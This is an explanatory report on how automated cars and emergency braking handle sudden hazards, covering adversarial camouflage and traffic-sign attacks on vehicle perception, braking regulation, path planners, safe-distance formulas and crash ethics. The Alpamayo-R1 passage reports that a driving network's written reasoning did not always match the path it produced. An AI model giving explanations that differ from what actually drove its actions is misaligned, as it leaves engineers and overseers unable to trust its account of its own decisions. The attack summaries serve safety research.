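Error rates measured on ordinary data are reliable only if mistakes happen by chance. An opponent looks for inputs that cause mistakes, and may try to fool several sensors at once, which would make the sensors' errors correlated.

Camouflage can make it harder for AI to identify military vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle. Its accuracy score fell from 86.6 on plain vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The vehicles were mostly still easy to see in these close-up photographs, and the difficulty was in telling similar types apart. Adding AI-edited images of camouflaged vehicles to the training data raised the score to 69.9, which recovered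 less than half of the loss. An opponent could also switch to a pattern that the edited images did not cover.

A second sensor can expose some deception. Reifschneider digitally added patterns to the hulls in images of drone boats, and the patterns hid the boats from the camera software in up to 29% of attempts. A real boat with these patterns would still appear on radar, so a system that compared radar and camera data would detect the mismatch. A drone boat that looks like a fishing vessel would create no mismatch, so Reifschneider also checked how the boats moved.

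Altered traffic signs can fool cars, but the danger is smaller than laboratory results suggested. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production car models against published methods for hiding signs from cars. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, but some worked every time on particular cars.

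They suggest that memory may be a major reason for this resistance. Once the tested cars had recognised a sign, they kept it in memory until they had passed it. An attacker hiding a sign therefore has to succeed at every look, while a fake sign has to work only once. If a car takes ten independent looks, a hiding method that works 80% of the time per look has an 11% chance of succeeding overall, compared with 89% for a faking method that works 20% of the time per look. The memory reduces misses but increases false alarms, as lowering a threshold would.

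*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that altered signs made production cars display a false speed limit or a false warning about children crossing in 97% of runs. The test covered only a few cars, in sunny weather, and measured what the cars displayed rather than whether they braked.

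## How a car chooses between braking, swerving and carrying on

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) essentially only decides whether and when to brake. An automated driving system can also steer, change lanes or slow down gently, and it compares these options many times a second.

### How automatic emergency braking works

Most AEB systems use a camera, a radar or both. Radar measures an object's distance and closing speed directly but gives little information about what the object is. A camera shows what the object is and which lane it is in, but measures distance less precisely. In sensor fusion, software matches each radar echo to an object in the camera image and combines the two into one estimate. For example, a steel plate in the road returns a strong echo, which the software can ignore if the camera shows a flat surface. But if the software requires both sensors to agree, the car may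 fail to brake for a pedestrian whom only one sensor detects.

The software next chooses which object to respond to. It uses the car's speed and steering angle to predict the strip of road the car is about to cover, and looks for the nearest object in that strip or moving into it. On a bend, a parked car can be straight ahead without being in the way, so a system that misjudges the curve may brake for it.

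The software calculates the time to collision with the chosen object. If a car at 50 km/h is 20 m behind another at 30 km/h, the time to collision is 3.6 seconds.

As this time runs down, AEB responds in stages. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes one simulated version. The software first estimates how long the driver would need to stop by dividing the car's speed by an assumed deceleration. At 50 km/h and 4 m/s², that is about 3.5 seconds. It warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't react in time, it applies 90%, 95% and then 100% braking as the time to collision falls below three successive thresholds. Many production cars start with much weaker braking, which alerts the driver and does less harm if the alarm is false. If the driver brakes too gently, AEB increases the braking force.

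AEB saves time mainly by detecting the danger sooner. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) cites estimates for a car at 120 km/h. An automated system needs about 170 milliseconds to sense that it must brake, and the car travels 6 m in that time. A human needs about 700 milliseconds to sense the danger and respond, during which the car travels 23 m.

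### Why the brakes come on late

Drivers often approach a slower car quickly because they are about to steer round it. If AEB braked as soon as the gap looked uncomfortable, it would interrupt many of these manoeuvres. Designers therefore usually delay hard braking until steering could no longer avoid the crash. By then a crash is almost certain without braking, so the system rarely brakes unnecessarily.

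The delay is a disadvantage at higher speeds, where a driver can start steering later than braking and still avoid a collision, as in the earlier pedestrian example. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), steering and braking together can start later still. The table shows the effect of the delay for a stationary obstacle, using the values from that example (braking at 8 m/s², or moving 1.5 m sideways at 6 m/s²). It ignores the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

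| Speed | Latest time to collision for braking | Latest time to collision for steering | Impact speed if the car brakes only when steering is no longer possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | None, the car stops |
| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.7 s | 22 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 0.7 s | 56 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.7 s | 77 km/h |

Waiting costs nothing in slow traffic. At 80 km/h, it turns a crash that the brakes could have prevented into one at 56 km/h.

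Braking hard for no reason is dangerous, especially on a fast road with another car close behind. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), designers therefore tune automatic emergency braking (AEB) for an extremely low rate of false alarms and accept more missed hazards in return. It adds that AEB systems at the time worked only at low speeds for the same reason.

AEB could in principle swerve too, but that is harder to do safely. The system must confirm that the space beside the car is clear, and a false alarm could steer the car into another vehicle. The driver is also still holding the wheel, and *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) warns that startled drivers may fight the steering. Disconnecting the wheel would prevent that, but raises liability questions if the system activates by mistake.

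### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the US regulator NHTSA share data. The PARTS report *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023.

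Nobody recorded how far each car drove or how often it came close to a crash, so PARTS used a method called quasi-induced exposure. This compares the number of crashes AEB should prevent with the number of control crashes, which AEB should not affect. If cars without AEB have 100 relevant crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars with AEB have 51 for every 100, the estimated reduction is 49%, even if one group drives much more than the other.

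The method assumes that AEB doesn't affect the number of control crashes, which are often ones in which another driver hits the car from behind. If sudden automatic braking causes more of those, the method overstates AEB's benefit. PARTS also knew only whether the factory had fitted AEB, not whether the driver had switched it off. Since every car with AEB also had a collision warning, the 49% reflects both features.

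The benefit is at least as large in more serious crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates a 55% reduction in front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

Results for pedestrians are weaker. The same study found that AEB with pedestrian detection reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%. The estimate for fatal and serious crashes was 10%, but there were too few of them to make it reliable. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports a much larger effect, with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

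The two results come from different samples and definitions. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* covered only models on which pedestrian AEB was optional. It compared crashes per insured vehicle year and also used quasi-induced exposure. Comparing cars of the same model removes many differences between vehicles, but buyers who pay extra for a safety feature may also drive more carefully. PARTS covered a much wider range of vehicles and included cyclists. The evidence supports a benefit for pedestrians, but the size of that benefit is uncertain.

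Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) also depends heavily on light and speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that, at night on roads without streetlights, cars with and without pedestrian AEB had no difference in pedestrian crashes. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that the system reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by about a third on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph, but made no difference where the limit was 50 mph or more. These gaps are serious because about 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

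Newer systems detect pedestrians better at night. In track tests by the motoring organisation AAA, cars drove at 25 mph towards a robotic dummy crossing the road. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. Results were mixed when the dummy wore the high-visibility clothing of roadside workers.

Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that cars with AEB had 13% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property, a smaller reduction than in the crash studies. This is consistent with the 49% figure because the claims include many kinds of crash that AEB does not address, such as reversing into a parked car.

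### The US rule and the dispute over false alarms

In May 2024, NHTSA required AEB on all new cars and light trucks under a standard called FMVSS 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the rule would prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year, and cost $354 million a year, mostly for software.

Automatic emergency braking must operate between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) when the obstacle is a vehicle, and up to 73 km/h (45 mph) when it is a pedestrian. On the test track, a car must avoid touching a dummy vehicle at speeds up to 100 km/h (62 mph). In the fastest runs, a robot presses the brake pedal to simulate a driver who brakes too gently. The car must also avoid a pedestrian mannequin in daylight and darkness.

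Two further tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. AEB must not brake hard in either test. These tests catch known weaknesses but cannot show how often a car would brake unnecessarily over millions of kilometres. NHTSA accepts that they are not comprehensive.

Carmakers objected mainly to the requirement for no contact. Toyota argued that AEB would have to brake earlier at high speeds, before it could know what the driver in front intended to do. The table above supports that concern. At 80 km/h, a car must brake 1.4 seconds before impact to avoid touching a stationary vehicle, although a driver could wait another 0.7 seconds and still steer round it. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or step back.

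The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, added that braking this suddenly could cause rear-end crashes. It simulated a test in which parked vehicles hide the pedestrian, and calculated that the car would have to respond within 0.35 seconds. A human driver following it could not react that fast. Carmakers proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h.

NHTSA (2024) rejected these requests. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 34 moderate or serious ones and one death. It also noted that the carmakers had offered no data showing that false alarms would become more common. But NHTSA had no such data either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same. Since it estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, false alarms would have to do a great deal of harm to reverse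 the result.

They also disputed that the industry could comply in time. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, only one car managed to avoid contact at every speed and in every scenario, and it still failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that AEB was improving quickly. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024.

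The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year still struggled at high speeds and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false alarms. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency makes the change final.

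Safety groups objected the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026), who heads the alliance Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the original rule gave carmakers more than five years. She also found it odd that the government was delaying the rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

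The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of those cars have AEB because of a voluntary commitment that carmakers made in 2016 (IIHS, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). A system can meet it by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, which is far short of avoiding a collision at 62 mph, though many current systems do much better than the commitment requires. Based on NHTSA's estimate of the benefits, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 more deaths, but the real number should be lower because many cars will meet the standard early.

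### How an automated car compares its options

An automated driving system cannot rely on a driver to steer, so it has to plan a complete path. It first predicts several possible actions for each nearby road user. A pedestrian at the kerb might have a 70% chance of waiting, 25% of walking across and 5% of running across. Five road users with three possible actions each produce 243 combinations, so the software concentrates on those that are likely or dangerous. The predictions also depend on what the car does, since a pedestrian who sees it slow down may decide to cross.

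The planner then generates candidate paths, each giving the car's position and speed at every moment over the next few seconds. A common method combines different sideways movements with different patterns of braking and acceleration. The planner discards paths that leave the road or that the tyres cannot follow. Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, so if the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, a car swerving at 6 m/s² has only about 5.3 m/s² left for braking.

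The planner scores each remaining path by adding up penalties. The penalty for a possible collision depends on its probability and severity, and there are smaller penalties for breaking traffic rules and for discomfort. The planner then chooses the path with the lowest total.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h and has an 80% chance of continuing into its path. After a 0.3-second delay, full braking would slow the car to 16 km/h before impact. Swerving into the opposite lane would just clear the pedestrian, but a bend hides part of that lane, and the planner estimates a 5% chance of hitting an oncoming car. This example uses invented penalties of 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h, 100 for hitting one at 16 km/h, 2,000 for a head-on crash and 40 for being hit from behind.

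| Option | Expected collision cost | Rules | Discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 80% × 1,000 = 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Brake | 80% × 100 + 5% × 40 = 82 | 0 | 5 | 87 |
| Swerve | 2% × 1,000 + 5% × 2,000 = 120 | 10 | 10 | 140 |

The car brakes, although it will probably hit the pedestrian. If it could see more of the opposite lane and the chance of a head-on crash fell below about 2.4%, swerving would score better. If the pedestrian had stepped out 20 m ahead, the car could have stopped in time, and the penalty for braking would have been only 7 points.

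The planner carries on only when the danger is very unlikely, which in this example means a chance below about 0.8% that the pedestrian will enter the car's path. Unlike AEB, the planner has no separate threshold for braking, but its penalties imply one. Setting those penalties also involves a judgment about how much risk the car may impose on one person to protect another, which engineers cannot settle by measurement.

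The planner repeats this process perhaps ten times a second. The car follows each path only until the next one replaces it, so the plan can change as soon as the pedestrian stops. If braking and swerving have similar scores, the planner may alternate between them and do neither properly, so designers often add a penalty for changing plans.

A good planner also acts before it is clear what other road users will do. If a pedestrian at the kerb looks as though they might cross, the car can slow from 50 to 30 km/h. With the same delay and braking, it could then stop in about 7 m instead of 16. Slowing adds a few seconds to the trip if the pedestrian waits, but it may remove the need for an emergency decision if they step out.

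### Separate modules or one network

In a modular system, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan the path. Engineers can test each program alone and, after a mistake, find out which one failed. But each program passes only a summary to the next. If the detector reports a pedestrian's position and speed but not that they are looking at a phone, the planner cannot take the phone into account.

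An end-to-end system uses one network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a path. Training adjusts the whole network to improve the final path, so the system can use clues that no engineer defined. But networks tend to do worse in unfamiliar situations, which matters in emergencies because recordings of ordinary driving contain very few near-crashes. Tests that replay recorded traffic can miss this problem, because the traffic doesn't react to the car and an early mistake doesn't put the car in a worse position, as it would on the road.

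End-to-end systems are also harder to check, so developers have tried to make them produce explanations for their decisions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, describes a network that writes out its reasoning as it produces a path. It does both in 99 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. Additional training made the written reasoning 37% more consistent with the path, which means the two had not always matched. An engineer investigating a crash therefore could not assume that the written reasoning gave the actual cause of the car's action.

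Many systems mix the two approaches. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes training its driving model end to end while having it output objects and road features that engineers can inspect. Separate software in the car then checks the paths the model proposes. This keeps much of the advantage of joint training, but the check cannot correct a faulty detection that both the model and the checking software rely on.

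An independent emergency brake with its own sensors could catch some of these errors, whichever kind of planner the car uses. The brake must estimate how long the car can follow the planner's path before it has to start an emergency response. *The Safety Shell* (2023) calls this the last safe intervention time.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a last-resort brake of this kind in simulation. The brake is meant for objects that enter the car's path too suddenly for the main sensors on the roof to process. The system ordered braking in all but 75 of the 140,292 avoidable collisions in which a vehicle ahead braked, but in only 76% of those in which something crossed the car's path.

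The lower figure is partly deliberate, because the system waits for several consecutive scans to agree. This kept false alarms to 1.1% of crossings that would have ended safely. Its designers expect the main planner to handle anything that is visible for longer. When the car was following a braking vehicle, only 18 simulations would have ended safely without the system braking, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The system braked in four of them.

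### A formula for a safe distance

A planner that weighs probabilities can accept a small risk of a crash in exchange for a smoother ride. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead sets limits that the car may not cross. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

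safe distance = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b_own) − v_lead² / (2 × b_lead)

Here v is the speed of the following car, v_lead is the speed of the car in front, t is the response time, and a is the most the following car might accelerate during that time. After that, the following car brakes at b_own or harder, while the car in front never brakes harder than b_lead. If the result is negative, any gap is safe.

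Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m before it starts braking, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The car in front stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m, which is a gap of two seconds.

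A 40 m gap is enough for the worst case the assumptions allow, so a following car that starts at least that far back and responds as described cannot hit the car in front. This guarantee does not depend on how likely the driver in front is to brake.

RSS has similar rules for cutting in, giving way and driving where parked vehicles block the view. Together, the rules are meant to ensure that a car following them never causes a crash, though another driver could still hit it, for example while it waits at a red light. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

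The assumptions matter a great deal, as changing one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| The following car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 59 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 57 m |
| The car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly | 65 m |
| The following car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² | 13 m |

A 40 m gap could be too short if the road is wet or the tyres are worn. It could also be too short if the car ahead crashes, because a car that hits a lorry stops much faster than it could by braking. The following car would hit the crashed car at about 51 km/h if it braked at 4 m/s², but would stop with about 2 m to spare if it braked at 8 m/s². A car should therefore use all its braking power in an emergency, even if the formula assumes less.

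Engineers could make the assumptions more cautious, but a car that always left a 65 m gap would be hard to use in traffic. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it. Assumptions about pedestrians are even harder to choose, because a car that assumed a child might run out from behind every parked vehicle would have to drive very slowly along most city streets. Someone therefore has to decide how fast a hidden child could reasonably be expected to move.

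The formula also takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. If the sensors miss the car in front, the software cannot calculate the distance to it, and the guarantee does not apply.

RSS can also help with AEB's late braking. *Vision Zero* proposes automatic preventive braking, which slows the car gently once the situation becomes dangerous instead of waiting for the last second. A gentle slowdown is unlikely to surprise the driver behind, so false alarms do less harm. Designers could therefore set the system to miss fewer real dangers and let it work at high speeds too.

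## When a car cannot avoid all harm

A planner that scores paths by adding up penalties will always find a lowest total, even if every path could injure someone. In the earlier example, the car would have swerved instead of braking if its designers had set the penalty for a head-on crash at nine times the penalty for hitting the pedestrian at 16 km/h, rather than 20 times. Engineers therefore need to justify the penalties they choose.

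Much of the debate starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either carry on and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In a common version for automated cars, the car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

### What the Moral Machine found

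The largest attempt to find out what the public wants was a website called the Moral Machine, which opened in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a car about to crash, and the visitor chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice would kill one group of up to five characters and spare another.

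The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were pedestrians or passengers. Software combined these factors largely at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered on its own.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an elderly one. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who crossed legally, women, fit people and people of higher status. Visitors' own age, income, politics and religion made little difference to these preferences among the 492,921 who answered questions about themselves.

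Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the "Southern" one, which includes Latin America and France. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women. People from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from more unequal countries cared more about status.

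### Why a survey cannot set the rules

Visitors to the website knew exactly who would die on each path, whereas a car can only estimate the probability of each outcome. Even a car that detects every pedestrian cannot tell which ones are executives. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty about outcomes and identities is unrealistic, and say they needed it to keep the study manageable.

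People answer these dilemmas differently when harm is uncertain. In the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants were more willing to save pedestrians at the driver's expense when the pedestrians were more likely to be hurt. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that the preferred action also differed strongly between people who imagined themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

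The Moral Machine's visitors also chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of such surveys, found that only the preferences for saving more people and for saving those who obey the law were consistent across studies. It advises against basing policy directly on the survey results.

Even a perfectly representative survey would measure what people prefer, which may differ from what a car may permissibly do. Visitors preferred to spare executives over homeless people, and few would accept that as a reason to program cars that way. Awad and colleagues argue that people must be willing to buy these cars and share the road with them, so a government that rejects a strong preference, such as the one for sparing children, should be ready to explain why. They do not argue that policymakers should simply follow the majority.

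### The German rules and the question of numbers

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) rejected that preference. The government appointed its members from fields including law, philosophy, engineering and the car industry. They agreed on 20 rules, three of which deal directly with unavoidable accidents.

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Under Rule 8, engineers cannot standardise a genuine choice between one life and another. A human driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully under German law but might not be blameworthy. A court can consider the circumstances afterwards, whereas a programmer has to decide before knowing them. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. A car that slows down near children because they are more likely to run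 out need not break this rule, since it slows before any accident is unavoidable and does not treat their lives as worth more.

Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reasoned that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If the software lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in the interest even of the people it later harms, much as vaccination is in the interest of the few who suffer side effects. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

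The commission left open what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger. Choosing the path that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to its members, but they could not fully agree and asked for more research. Suppose a car that cannot stop is heading for three people and could steer towards one person beside them. On that view, the car should steer if the one person counts as already in danger, but if they are safe until the car turns, steering sacrifices them. The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is also hard to meet, because a rule of saving the larger group would help people who travel in groups more than someone who usually cycles alone.

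Lawmakers have been more willing to ban cars from weighing people's personal features than to decide whether the number of people at risk should count. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving contains this ban but does not specify whether a car may harm one person to save several. In 2022, the European Union put a similar ban into its approval rules for fully automated vehicles and added that a car must not put its occupants' lives above those of people outside it.

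In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In March, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described a draft of the regulations that required a car to "aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. That wording does not specify whether one grave injury is worse than several lighter ones.

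### Sharing out risk

Another approach is to decide how to distribute risk among road users, most of whom will never be hurt. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission, treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this idea into a planner. For each path, it calculates a risk for every road user:

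risk = probability of a collision × harm to that person

The planner estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using the speeds and masses involved, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit. It treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people in vehicles, but does not use age, gender or other personal features.

The planner then compares paths using three main principles:

- Least total risk, which favours the path with the lowest average risk per person.
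- Equal treatment, which favours the path with the smallest average difference in risk between any two people.
- Protection of the worst-off, which favours the path on which the greatest possible harm to anyone is smallest, however unlikely that harm is.

These principles can conflict even in ordinary traffic, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an automated car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road while another car, with only a driver, approaches. If the automated car passes close to the cyclist, it has a 100 in a million chance of hitting them, with a harm of 0.6. The cyclist's risk is then 60 in a million, and nobody else is at risk. If the automated car moves further out, the cyclist is safe, but there is a 50 in a million chance of a head-on crash, with a harm of 0.7 to each of the two people in the cars. Each of them has a risk of 35 in a million.

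| Measure | Pass close to the cyclist | Move further out | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk (per million) | 20 | 23 | Pass close |
| Average difference in risk (per million) | 40 | 23 | Move out |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.6 | 0.7 | Pass close |
| Highest risk to one person (per million) | 60 | 35 | Move out |

Passing close gives the lowest total risk but puts all of it on the cyclist. The last two rows show two ways of protecting the worst-off person, which lead to different choices. If the car considers only the severity of the possible harm, not its likelihood, it should pass close, because a head-on crash would be worse. If the worst-off person is the one with the highest risk, the car should move out.

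None of the principles is acceptable alone. Under equal treatment, a path that gave all three people a risk of 60 in a million would rank above either of these paths, although nobody would be better off than on the first path. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore add the principles together, using weights that they leave society to choose. But equal weights do not give the principles equal influence. In the example, the greatest possible harm differs between the paths by 0.1 and the average risk by about 3 in a million, so the harm term would almost entirely determine the result. The planner can shrink that term by raising it to a power, which somebody must also choose.

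Setting a maximum acceptable risk can also change the answer. This rules out any path whose risk exceeds a set limit if another path is available. A limit of 50 in a million per person would rule out passing close to the cyclist. A limit of 30 in a million would rule out both ways of overtaking, so the car would wait behind the cyclist.

The other principle gives less weight to the risk faced by someone who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. This discourages people from stepping in front of automated cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. But it would be hard for software to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running from danger.

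In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one that considered only the automated car's own risk. The highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with their planner, while the highest risks to the car itself were similar. Simulated collisions provided weaker evidence because there were few of them. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

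A later simulation study, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), also found that a planner reduced overall risk when it counted the risk from every road user's perspective. This suggests that the fairer choice is often also the safer one, although the overtaking example shows that it isn't always.

### Whether such dilemmas are too rare to matter

Many engineers and some philosophers consider trolley problems a distraction. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) attributes one argument for this view to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich: a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma, while a car moving too fast to avoid one is unlikely to have enough control to choose whom to hit.

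Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car in a real dilemma should brake in a straight line because, given how tyres grip and how little information the car has, this is always less risky than swerving. Braking is a sensible default when people are in danger whether the car brakes or swerves. The argument is less convincing when the space beside the car is probably clear, because at 80 km/h a car can still steer round an obstacle after it is too late to stop.

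Keeling replies that trolley problems are useful even if no car ever meets one, because they help show which features of a choice matter morally. Physicists similarly use laws about ideal gases, although no such gases exist. In one example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an automated car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake instead, although more people would die. If that is right, a planner that only minimised total risk would be wrong to ram the motorcyclist, and there must be a moral difference between causing harm and allowing it.

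He gives a similar answer to critics who say that real crashes involve uncertainty. Calculating expected harm requires a judgment of how bad each outcome is, and trolley problems can inform that judgment, but they cannot show how to combine it with probabilities. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) compares a one in two chance that one person dies with a one in three chance that two people die. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67), but it exposes one person to a higher risk than anyone faces in the second.

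Krügel and Uhl also argue that the focus on unavoidable crashes misses most of the ethical choices a car makes, because ordinary driving constantly moves risk from one person to another. A car that keeps away from a lorry on its left may drive closer to a cyclist on its right. A Google patent they cite describes both moving away from a large vehicle towards a smaller one, which protects the car's own occupants, and leaving extra room for vulnerable road users. Slowing down protects pedestrians but delays passengers, and braking more readily puts the driver behind at more risk.

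Krügel and Uhl studied how people would share such risks by asking 1,807 people in Germany to position an automated car between two other road users, using a slider with 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined themselves inside the automated car and this slightly raised their own risk. The shift was small, about two steps for each extra person. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92% knew that the middle was safest for the automated car, so confusion is unlikely to explain the result. However, in the survey any collision would kill everyone involved, so the results cannot show how people would weigh a likely minor collision against an unlikely fatal one.

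## How automated cars have performed in sudden conflicts

An automated car can avoid crashes by staying out of dangerous situations or by reacting well to them. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) call the first conflict avoidance and the second collision avoidance. A company's crash rate reflects both, so to judge the reaction alone, researchers put the car and a reference driver into the same simulated emergency and compare the results.

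### Two models of an attentive driver

Waymo's older reference driver, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), represents a sober person who is already looking at the danger when it begins. Waymo (2022) published the method for estimating when that person would react. It measures reaction time from the moment events stop matching what the driver expected. The model's reaction time varies between emergencies because a car that brakes gently and then harder takes longer to recognise as a threat than one that brakes hard at once.

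Scanlon and colleagues point out that no real person is as consistent as the NIEON model, which makes it a stricter benchmark than the average driver. But it simulates only the reaction, starting from the automated car's position and speed when the conflict begins, so it cannot show whether a human would have approached differently.

In June 2026, researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a successor model that Waymo calls ReD (Reference Driver). ReD also chooses a manoeuvre and can change it as the situation develops. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that the model repeats at every time step.

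The simulated driver does not know the exact distance and speed of the car ahead. It has to infer them from the size of the car's image on the eye and from how fast that image grows, an effect called looming. For a car of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, the image grows at roughly:

looming rate = w × v / d²

The image of a car ahead grows only a quarter as fast at twice the distance. The model cannot detect growth below a set threshold, so, like people, it is late to detect that a distant car is braking.

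The model then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. It favours paths that follow the rules, such as staying in lane, until the vehicle visibly breaks one. At each step, it scores how badly the driver's current plan would turn out and adds the result to a running total, which the paper calls accumulated surprise. The driver keeps to the current plan until the total reaches a threshold, then makes a new one.

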